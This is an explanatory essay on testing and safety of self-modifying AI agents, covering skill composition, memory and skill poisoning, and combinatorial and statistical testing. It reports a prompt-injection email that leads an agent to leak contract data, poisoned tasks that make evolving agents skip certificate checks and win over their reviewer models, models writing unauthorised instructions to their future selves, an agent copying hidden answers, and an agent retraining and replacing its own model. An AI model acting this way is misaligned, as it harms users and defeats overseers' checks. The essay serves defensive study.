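Suppose somebody asks the maintenance agent to announce each new release of the code library. The agent finds a ready-made skill that posts text to a website and proposes to add it. Its gate runs the skill in an empty test environment, where the skill only posts a sample announcement, so the gate accepts it. Months earlier, the same gate accepted a skill that reads the library's settings files, including passwords, to work out why an installation failed. That was reasonable too, because the skill doesn't send data anywhere. But the gate checked each skill separately, so it didn't detect that an agent with both can read a password and publish it.

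Spera proved in 2026 that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in ClawHub, a public registry of downloadable skills for agents. Its measurement framework, SkillReact, searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, handling passwords and starting other programs. It then checks the capabilities it finds against ten forbidden combinations. A skill that can both read files and send data out, for example, matches the pattern for data theft.

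Wang and colleagues analysed 1,520 skills, of which 869 matched a forbidden pattern of capabilities on their own. The other 651 counted as individually safe, meaning only that none had all the capabilities in any one pattern. When the researchers pooled the capabilities of each of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 47,075 pairs (22.25%) matched at least one pattern. In 72% of the flagged pairs, one skill could read files and the other could send data out.

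At that rate, ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would have an average of ten flagged pairs out of 45. But people choose skills for a purpose, so a real agent could have more or fewer.

SkillReact tends to flag too many pairs because it searches for telltale words and code without determining what a skill does. A line of documentation saying that a skill needs no passwords may count as a sign that it handles them. Wang and colleagues audited a sample of 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, to find out how many were genuine. A hit is one pair matching one pattern, and since a pair can match several, the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. Two language models from different companies assessed each hit, and a person made the final decision. A hit counted as valid if both skills actually had the capabilities in question and the risk was plausible.

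The share of valid hits ranged from 1 in 20 for the rarest pattern to 9 in 20 for the most reliable one. For data theft, by far the most common pattern, it was 2 in 20. Weighting each pattern by its frequency gives an overall validity of 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for the auditor's errors. The only auditor saw both models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 on which they agreed. The models may have been right, or the auditor may have relied on their verdicts.

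### Why the percentages don't give a rate of harm

Multiplying 22.25% by 18.2% gives about 4%, but this could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many pairs of safe skills are dangerous, because the first percentage counts pairs and the second counts hits. Suppose ten flagged pairs have 20 hits between them, and four of those hits are valid. Multiplying would suggest that two of the ten pairs are risky. The actual number would be one if all four valid hits belonged to the same pair, or four if each belonged to a different pair.

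Wang and colleagues report the product, 4.05%, as a projection that holds only if each pair's hits are either all valid or all invalid. Without that assumption, they can conclude only that risky pairs don't outnumber valid hits. They estimate 14,356 valid hits from an audit of 200 hits, which would cap risky pairs at 6.78% of the total if the estimate is accurate.

Even an exact count of risky pairs would measure only opportunities for harm. A pair causes harm only if somebody installs both skills, the agent's software makes both available in one session, and the model uses them together for the harmful purpose. Wang and colleagues studied this last step by directly asking models to download a program from the internet and run it, with a relevant pair of skills described in their instructions. Each Claude model got the same request nine times across the same three pairs. Haiku 4.5 issued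 both commands every time. Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine. The skills were the same for every model, so the difference must lie in the models' dispositions.

A control experiment on six models from other companies supports the same conclusion. It kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, with 18 runs for each condition. The models complied in 17 runs with no skills, in 11 or 12 with a single skill, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the pair that SkillReact classifies as dangerous. The dangerous pair did not make the models more likely to comply with the harmful request.

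However, this control can measure only willingness, because it recorded the models' replies and gave them no tools. The Claude models did have a tool for running commands, but that tool can download and run a program without any skill. Neither setup could therefore show that a pair of skills gives an agent a means of harm it would otherwise lack. Showing that would require an agent that can reach the network only through one of its skills. SkillReact measures how often the ingredients for harm come together, and the trials suggest that what happens next depends mostly on the request and the model.

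Wang and colleagues also propose a check at installation that combines the new skill's capabilities with those of everything already installed and compares the total with the ten patterns. It takes less than a millisecond. Unlike the maintenance agent's gate in the example, this gate would examine the whole set. It would catch every match with the ten patterns if SkillReact had identified each skill's capabilities correctly. But many of its warnings would probably be false alarms, since only about one in five matches proved correct in the audit.

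### Following the data from skill to skill

A stricter test checks whether data can pass from one skill to the other. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, built KnotScryer, a program that links two skills only if the second accepts the kind of data the first produces, the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input, and the skills' own files contain evidence that the agent can do both. The program then searches for chains of linked skills along which private data or untrusted text could reach a forbidden operation, such as running code or sending the data to an outsider.

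KnotScryer found 612 such chains among 13,598 skills that had passed ClawHub's security review. Li and colleagues compared them with the results of a Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time. The scanner had rated every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and flagged at least one skill in another 522. Its labels were missing or incomplete for the remaining six. The scanner therefore gave some warning for most chains, but only about individual skills and never about the chain as a whole.

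In one of their cases, an agent has a skill that reads a person's inbox and another that sends email to any address. The user asks the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever needs attention. An attacker posing as a business partner has sent a message that asks for the emails about an audit and names the sending skill. The agent reads it, collects the contract amounts and vendor names from another message, and sends them to the attacker.

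Li and colleagues tested all 612 chains this way, planting text where the first skill would read it, on three agent frameworks (the software that runs a model as an agent) with three models each. They made two attempts per chain and counted the chain as exploited if either succeeded. On average, 79.2% of chains were exploited. The lowest and highest rates, 51.1% and 96.9%, came from the same model, GPT-5.5, in different frameworks.

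The leak arises from an interaction between the two skills, because one only reads data and the other only sends it. The attack also needs a hostile message and a model that follows it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes stopped when they detected signs of danger. In some of Wang and colleagues' trials, by contrast, hidden instructions produced no forbidden command in 27 attempts. Both studies tested Sonnet 4.6, but the tasks, the planted text and the choice of skills all differed, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

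KnotScryer appears to have missed many harmful combinations. On a subset of 1,062 popular skills, it produced 13 candidate combinations, while a cruder method that matches skills by risk labels produced 829,462. Li and colleagues tested attacks using 500 random candidates from the cruder method's list, and 204 of them (41%) worked on the Hermes framework. At that rate, roughly 340,000 combinations would be exploitable on Hermes alone. On the other two frameworks, 7% and 1.6% worked. The 13 chains are therefore better understood as a short list of combinations that work nearly everywhere than as evidence that nearly all others are harmless. The number of exploitable combinations depends heavily on the software around the skills.

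### Outputs that come back as inputs

An agent can also run into untested situations without acquiring anything from outside. Suppose the maintenance agent has to install a package while the package server is down. It installs an old copy from the local disk instead. This works, so it saves a note that packages install reliably from the local disk. Three months later, the server is running normally and the local copy has a known security hole, but the agent reads its note and installs the old copy anyway.

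The note was accurate when the agent wrote it. Even if the designers had tested the agent on hundreds of installation jobs before release, none of those tests could have included this note, because it didn't exist yet. Counting components and their versions doesn't capture the problem well, because a memory file can hold any text and so has a practically unlimited number of possible versions.

Besides storing memories, an agent may save a procedure as a skill, edit a file that it will read again next week, or add its own work to the examples that train its next version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, finds the same pattern in all of these cases. Information that was legitimate at first becomes unsafe when it is kept longer, given more authority or applied more widely than its original conditions justify. An observation can come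 to be treated as evidence, then as an instruction, and then as a standing rule. The survey therefore distinguishes permission to store information from authority to act on it. The maintenance agent had good reason to record that the local copy had worked once, but it was wrong to treat that record as advice for every later job.

Sometimes the text a system saves for its own later use is an instruction from the start. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they later used to resume long tasks.

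### Saved skills that repeat an earlier harm

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested whether saved skills alone can cause harm in later tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a small script that runs automatically in a code repository and sends local settings files to a team address. The user wants the script saved as the standard, so the agent turns the job into a skill. Many tasks later, in a new session, the user asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the code, a request that is harmless without the skill. The agent follows the skill and sets up a script that sends the settings file out.

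The experiment had 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode began with nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, alternating between three malicious and three harmless, and the agent could update its skills after every group of three. The episode ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Mao and colleagues erased the conversation, files and running programs after each task and kept only the skill library, so any lasting influence had to pass through the library. They tested four agent frameworks, each with five or six methods of learning skills, for a total of 21 combinations.

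For harm to carry over to a new session, the agent has to write an unsafe skill, retrieve it later, and follow it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second automated judge). On average across the combinations, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new-session tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 1.5%, and the agents still completed about half of the new session's work.

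In the control, learning from harmless tasks produced very little of the risk, so the risk requires both skill learning and harmful examples to learn from. Mao and colleagues instead attribute it to skill learning itself, because it was spread across combinations. The model's willingness to carry out malicious tasks also matters. With no skill learning at all, the agents already completed between 44% and 65% of these tasks, depending on the framework. All four frameworks ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a model that refused more of the tasks would have had fewer harmful successes to save.

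A reader could spot a saved unsafe skill without knowing the rest of the library, because the skill is a single bad component. Whether it does harm depends on the rest of the system. In the OpenClaw framework, the learning method SkillOpt wrote very broad unsafe skills, but they did no harm in the new session because the agent never retrieved them. Another method, AutoSkill, led to harm in 14.7% of new-session tasks on OpenClaw and 29.3% on Codex. An unsafe skill can remain unused until a change in how the agent searches its library causes the agent to retrieve it.

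A gate based on usefulness would have accepted many of the skills. Learning increased the number of harmless tasks completed in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also increased the harm done on malicious tasks in 17, often because one skill contained both a good procedure and an unsafe step. Pu and colleagues also cite work in which the growing number of skills made it harder for an agent to find the right one and lowered its performance.

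In two combinations, Mao and colleagues also varied how many malicious tasks the agent saw. Harm in the new session averaged 16.0% after none, 35.3% after the first three and 41.3% after all nine, so the first three accounted for most of the increase. The 16.0% is much higher than the very low average in the harmless-tasks control, which suggests that these two combinations were riskier than most to begin with.

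The proposed remedy, SafeEvolve, reviews a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. A reviewing model marks unsafe passages, and a second step may delete or narrow them but may not add text. SafeEvolve also lowers the rank of skills later involved in harmful outcomes and eventually removes them from the library. On OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of the session's work that the agent completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it kept completion at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

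A comparison version that used the same machinery but checked only for usefulness lowered harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Most of the reduction in harm therefore seems to come from managing the library more carefully, and only the last few percentage points from checking for danger.

### An instruction that outlives its cause

Pu and colleagues recount the Hyperagents experiment, which tracked a bad instruction through successive versions of an agent. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether someone who controls only a self-modifying coding agent's practice tasks can make its later versions write insecure code. The tasks were to write programs that fetch web pages over an encrypted connection. Such a program normally checks a certificate that establishes the website's identity, and without this check an impostor can intercept the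 traffic. The test servers all used self-signed certificates, so only programs that skipped the check could pass.

Roesner and Kohno ran Hyperagents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, twice on these poisoned tasks and twice on a clean set that differed only in having trusted certificates. By the second or third generation of the poisoned runs, the system had given itself a standing instruction to skip the check. After five generations, they tested each resulting agent three times on ten new tasks that used ordinary public addresses and gave no reason to skip the check. Both poisoned agents wrote insecure code in all 30 of their solutions, while the clean agents never did. The poisoned agents also wrote insecure code in all 15 solutions to tasks where fetching a page was incidental, such as installing a package.

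The researchers got similar results with the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), and with a Darwin Gödel Machine after they changed one of its internal prompts. They then let one contaminated agent of each kind keep evolving for several more generations on four sets of tasks.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (prompt changed) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
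| Clean tasks with trusted certificates | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security tasks, plus one on certificates | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this fault | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

*Insecure solutions to the new tasks after further evolution*

The clean tasks didn't remove the instruction because it didn't lower the score. A program that skips the check still fetches the page from an honest server and passes every test, so selection doesn't favor removing the instruction. The added certificate task failed because it didn't mention encrypted connections. The agent solved it without applying the bad instruction about half the time, so a pass revealed little about the instruction. Only tasks written by people who already knew about the fault made much difference, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA kept a conditional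 version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the faulty tool alongside a new, correct one. Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on repairing the descendants of a bad change, or on whether repairs last once the system resumes changing itself.

The clean runs rule out the model's ordinary habits as the cause of the insecure code, which came from a single bad component. In Hyperagents, that component was a sentence or two of plain English that anyone could have read. SICA has a review committee of three language-model judges, but in the runs with the model Qwen3.5, all three endorsed skipping the check unconditionally because it raised the score. Roesner and Kohno then added a security reviewer with instructions to veto unsafe changes. It approved the change in the first generation, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. It rejected the change in the next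 generation, and the agent's solutions were safe after that.

The same poisoned tasks had very different effects depending on the model and the system around it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote only tools that were safe by default when it ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the attack succeeded against it in both other systems. In SICA, its instruction was to provide a way to skip the check "when needed", and it then skipped the check every time. In one of two runs on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, built a tool that was unsafe by default but never used it, and all its solutions to the new tasks were secure. Qwen3.5 almost always used the unsafe tools it had built. If someone replaced the smaller model in such an agent with one more inclined to use its tools, the new model might well use the unsafe tool. Nobody has run that exact experiment, since each model here built its own tools.

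The Darwin Gödel Machine also resisted the attack until Roesner and Kohno changed its prompt, which had instructed it to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Its designers wrote that instruction to stop the agent from tailoring itself to the benchmark, but it seems to have accidentally protected the agent from the attack as well.

### Replacing the model everything shares

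Changing the underlying model affects more pairs of components than any other change, because the prompts, notes and skills all work through it. Roesner and Kohno found a small example while setting up their tests. Hyperagents removed the correct answers from the current files to hide them from the agent, but left them in the project's version history. Sonnet 4.5 found them there and copied them. The original experiments had used an older model on this kind of task, and it may never have looked there. The flaw may have been harmless until the model changed, and it then became serious without any change to the surrounding code.

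In that case people chose the new model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that replaced its own model. The setup used an open-weights model, which people can download, run and alter on their own machines. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that scored 0% at translating plain requests into an invented query language. The experimenters told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly, without mentioning training. The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained it further, and installed the result as the model for both the application and future copies of itself.

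Irregular found that this depended strongly on the agent's abilities and surroundings. Access to the model's weights and to training tools made agents more likely to propose retraining, while a clear way to repair the application's own code made them less likely to do so. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, though they completed the whole replacement less reliably.

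The training tools and the means of installing a model both worked as intended, and an engineer might have good reason to give an agent either one. The problem arose because the agent had both, along with an instruction that specified a result but not a method. It also depended on the agent's disposition to choose retraining over an ordinary software fix.

The replacement also brought changes nobody had asked for. In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, a model lost a refusal behaviour it had learned earlier. Either change reached every service and coding agent that ran on the shared model, including those unrelated to the original fault. If the maintenance agent replaced its model in the same way, all 19 of its other components, including the prompt it uses to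 review its own patches, would be working with a model they had never been tested with.

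## What testing can cover, and how long its results stay valid

Checking every configuration of the 20-component maintenance agent would take thousands of years, but 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of component versions, because each test exercises 190 pairs at once.

Combinatorial testing uses this overlap. A covering array of strength t is a list of tests in which, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears at least once. A factor is anything a tester can set, such as a component's version or whether the package server is running.

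### Building a covering array by hand

Four of the agent's components, each with versions 0, 1 and 2, have 81 possible configurations. They form six pairs, each with nine combinations of versions, for a total of 54 such combinations.

The array has one row for each of the nine combinations of the first two components. In each row, the third component's number is the sum of the first two, minus 3 if that sum is above 2. The fourth is the sum of the second and third, reduced in the same way.

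| Test | Diagnosing prompt | Patching prompt | Database skill | Test runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the nine combinations exactly once. Two components alone need nine tests, so no shorter list could work. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) includes an equivalent array from a method published in 1938. But the array covers only nine of the 27 combinations of the first three components, so it would miss a fault that occurs only with version 0 of both prompts and version 1 of the database skill.

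*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) explains that small arrays can be joined into larger ones. The agent's 20 components can be arranged in a grid with four columns and five rows. In each of the first nine tests, all the components in a grid column use the same version number, taken from the array above. In each of 11 more tests, all the components in a grid row use the same version number, taken from an 11-test array for five factors. Any two components are in different columns or different rows, so either the first nine tests or the other 11 cover all combinations of their versions.

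That makes 20 tests for a system with 3.5 billion configurations. The minimum can't be much lower. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 tests as the minimum for ten three-valued factors, and 20 factors need at least as many.

Random tests show why the number grows so slowly. If n factors have v values each, a random test contains any given t-way combination with probability 1/v^t. The chance that N random tests all miss it is about e^(−N/v^t). There are C(n,t) × v^t combinations to cover, where C(n,t) is the number of groups of t factors, so the expected number still missing falls to about one when

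$$N \approx v^t \ln\left(\binom{n}{t} v^t\right)$$

For fixed t and v, the number of tests needed grows roughly as v^t log n. The agent would need about 67 random tests, compared with 20 designed ones, and doubling its components to 40 would raise the number of random tests only to 80.

Covering larger combinations, or factors with more possible values, increases the number of tests much more than adding components does. The *Table for CA(4,k,6)* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives a count of 6,015 tests to cover all four-way combinations of 20 factors with six values each. That is still a tiny fraction of the system's 3.7 million billion possible configurations.

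Adding a version also requires few new tests. If one of the agent's components gains a fourth version, the tester can cover all 57 new pairs in three tests by running the new version with every other component at version 0, then at version 1, then at version 2.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering arrays are useful only if most failures require only a few conditions to trigger them. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared records of real failures from several domains and counted how many conditions had to be present at once to cause each one.

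The medical-device data came from 15 years of US product recalls. Of 109 recalls with enough detail, 97% involved flaws that tests of all pairs of settings could detect, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. The study's new data were 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data. A later NIST handbook, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, reports that a single condition triggered 67% of those failures, at most two triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

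Testing all pairs of input values did less well on the planning software of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study in which this method found more than 80% of two kinds of planning bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces.

Failures probably need so few conditions because of how ordinary programs are structured. NASA (2012) gives the example of a device that fails when its altitude setting is zero and its flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty line sits inside a check on flow, which sits inside a check on altitude. A failure that needed six conditions might need six nested checks, which programmers don't often write.

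These records may undercount complicated failures. Kuhn and colleagues left out 233 of the 342 recalls because the reports gave too little detail about the conditions, and a failure with five causes is harder to diagnose and describe than a failure with one. The browser and server figures may overstate the number of conditions involved, since the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* later listed six studies with maximums of four to six factors, one of which used planted errors, and called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now states as a rule that nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but adds that testing combinations of up to six factors can't guarantee finding every defect.

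### Learned components and inputs nobody listed

Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software in which each factor has a small set of distinct values and behavior does not depend on complicated sequences of events. A self-modifying agent often meets neither condition, because a memory file can hold any text and what the agent does today may depend on the order of its jobs last month.

When a factor has too many values to test, testers sort them into classes that should behave alike and try one value from each. This makes sense for the flow setting, because the program treats every value below 2.2 the same way. Language models have no such visible thresholds. In Liu's experiments with five agent components, rewriting the instructions in a different style but with the same meaning changed which combinations worked best. A tester would have put those versions of the instructions in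 one class and tried only one of them. The six studies of failure records all concern conventional software, so they can't show whether failures of learned components also depend on only a few conditions.

Agents also contain a lot of conventional code, known as the harness, which interprets the model's replies, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of the job. Combinatorial testing should work better there, but developers have left much of this code untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, concentrating on harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the agents' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. A test can run a line without detecting a fault in it, so the researchers also planted small artificial faults. The tests caught 34% of them on average, from under 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code.

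Coverage was lowest where the inputs were hardest to list. In a sample of 700 decision points, the tests tried every outcome at 26% and no outcome at 50%. They tried every outcome at 38% of the decisions that handle tool requests, which follow a fixed format. The figure was only 14% for decisions that coordinate the agent's steps, which can depend on everything that has happened in the job so far. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's better results partly to reusable test utilities that imitate realistic model replies and sequences of events. Better engineering can therefore close some of the gap.

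Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write new tests and gives the model a description of what each part of the harness requires from the others. It found 122 real bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets before saving its history. It removed secrets inside a list but missed those in a list within another list, so a test with a simpler input would have passed.

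HarnessTester found only 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, even though the researchers had pointed it to the faulty function or class each time. The best general-purpose tools found two. Automatic test writing is improving quickly from a low base, but when such a tool finds no bugs, that is still weak evidence that none remain.

Safety tests also have gaps. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAudit to estimate how much three benchmarks of agent safety leave out. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another, possibly malicious one.

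SafeAudit turns each benchmark into a short list of rules that prevent the unsafe behaviour the benchmark exposes. It then gives the agent those rules and tests it on hundreds of new scenarios written by a language model. If the agent still acts unsafely in a scenario, Chen and colleagues count that scenario as one the benchmark missed. They report that the benchmarks missed more than 20% of the scenarios. Across 12 simulated environments, the average share missed was 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B, all of them small, older models.

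This measure mixes gaps in the benchmark with the agent's failure to apply rules it has been given. On one benchmark, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 6.6% to 13.4% of the scenarios, depending on the environment, while Qwen3-32B did so in 28% to 46%. Since both were tested on the same benchmark, the difference must come from the models. The program that judged the results was wrong about 8.5% of the time in an earlier validation, which is large enough to matter for GPT-5's low figures. Chen and colleagues show that passing a benchmark doesn't rule out unsafe behaviour with the same tools, but their percentages aren't estimates of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

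### How many hours without failure are enough

Testers can also measure how often a system fails, without looking for particular faults. They run it in conditions like those of real use and count the failures. Suppose failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a lucky run would have had only a 5% chance:

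$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Civil aviation's target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is about 10^−9 per hour. Testing to that level takes about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years on one machine.

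Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, concluded in 1993 that statistical testing could not establish such low failure rates. They also considered two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the falling number of bugs as engineers repair a program, but this still took far too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Experiments had called that independence into question, and testing cannot feasibly confirm it at such low failure rates.

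Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini also found that evidence from good development practice and from experience with similar products couldn't support claims near 10^−9 either.

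If each change makes the earlier evidence worthless, the 3 billion hours must all come from the same version. A system that changes every day would need 125 million copies running in parallel for 24 hours, and one that changes every week would need about 18 million running for the whole week. The copies would also have to run under a realistic variety of conditions, since running the same job on all of them would only repeat the same result.

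Ordinary targets are much easier to reach. If the maintenance agent's owner will tolerate one harmful patch per 1,000 jobs, 3,000 consecutive jobs without a harmful patch are enough. At 100 jobs a day, one copy of the agent would need a month, and 30 copies could finish in a day. One harmful patch during testing would raise the requirement to about 4,700 jobs. Every harmful patch must also be detected, which may be the hardest part when the harm is a security hole that nobody has exploited yet.

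### What evidence carries over to the next version

Most changes leave some earlier evidence useful. If the maintenance agent adds a note about leap years, its record on database upgrades is probably still relevant. Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao worked out in 2020 how an assessor can use an old system's record when its replacement is thought to be better.

In their method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as how reliable the old system probably is and how likely the new one is to be at least as reliable. Many probability distributions would fit those beliefs. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer, so that the result doesn't depend on details the assessor made up.

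Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below some limit, and 99% confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the two beliefs are never wrong together, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 5% plus 1%, or 6%. The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident that the new version also meets the limit, without running any new tests.

The same calculation gives at least 85% after ten such changes and no guarantee after 95. Confidence need not fall that far in practice, because running each version also produces new evidence.

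To carry evidence over in this way, the assessor needs good grounds for the 99%, and both versions must face the same kind of work. An agent that writes its own notes and skills can break the assumption about the same kind of work, because it changes its own inputs. The usual calculations also assume that failures are independent and that each version has a fixed probability of failure.

"Better" must also mean less prone to the failures that matter. In Roesner and Kohno's poisoned runs, the rewritten agents scored higher on their tasks because they had learned to skip a security check. An assessor who relied on the scores would have confidently judged each version an improvement and carried over a clean security record that no longer applied.

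### Rerunning only the affected tests

Rerunning a full test suite after every small change is slow, so engineers often use regression test selection to pick the tests the change could affect. A tool records which files or functions each test uses. When a file or function changes, the tool reruns the tests that used it and keeps the earlier results for the rest. Change impact analysis traces everything that depends on a changed part, directly or through other parts, and lists what might now behave differently.

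Running only the tests that a change could affect can save substantial time in ordinary software. In 2015, Milos Gligoric, Lamyaa Eloussi and Darko Marinov tested a tool called Ekstazi on 32 open-source projects. The tool, which tracks the files each test depends on, cut total testing time by 32% on average. Researchers call a selection method safe if it never skips a test that the change could cause to fail, but this guarantee holds only if the recorded dependencies are complete and nothing outside the code has changed.

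An agent can have dependencies that are missing from the record. Suppose the maintenance agent saves a long note about past repairs. The note takes up so much of the model's limited input that the module assembling the input drops an older instruction to back up the database. The test for database upgrades ran before the note existed, so no record links the two, and the tool skips the only test that would have failed.

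If a test selection tool recorded every possible dependency, it would select the whole suite whenever a prompt, note or skill changed, because they all share one language model. Selection would then save nothing. It is most useful for the parts of an agent with limited, explicit dependencies, such as a code search tool, and least useful for the text that guides the model.

The model's varying output makes regression testing even harder. Suppose a change lowers the agent's success rate on some job from 95% to 90%. A single rerun would most likely still pass, and a tester would need about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of statistical significance.

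One way around this is to test the agent without its model. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace the model with a stand-in that gives fixed replies, record each step the agent takes, and check the steps automatically. Such tests are repeatable and practical to run after every change, and they help locate the part that failed. But they can't show how a different model would reply. If the agent replaced its own model, as one did in Irregular's experiment, these tests would give the same results as before.

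### Twice as many changes, with no more of them undone

If untested interactions were seriously damaging software as often as their number might suggest, a company that suddenly doubled its rate of change should see some sign of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that did double its rate of change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

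Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, and by the end about 90% of them carried a label marking them as AI-authored. AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. They call this their more conservative estimate and can't determine the exact size of the effect because the developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

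The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. This is some of the best available evidence that producing AI-written code much faster need not raise the failure rate. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so smaller, safer edits don't explain the result. However, because the total number of changes grew, developers still had more reverts to deal with.

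Code review changed much more than the revert rate did. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

Reverts are a coarse measure of quality, because people revert a change only if they notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may stay hidden longer, and those triggered only by an unusual combination of conditions are the least likely to appear before a study ends. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew by a factor of 2.6 at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't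 tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones the AI had introduced.

The company's developers still directed the work, and the AI tools that wrote each change didn't control the engineers and automated reviewers who judged it. The maintenance agent, by contrast, can edit its own test suite. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the study can't show whether the gain was smaller in older code because that code had more hidden dependencies.

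## Proving properties of a system part by part

Thousands of tests can miss a fault that occurs only through an unusual coincidence, because tests sample a system's behaviour. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it is hard to get for a system with many parts. If the system also changes itself, somebody has to work out after each change how much of the proof still holds.

### Model checking and state explosion

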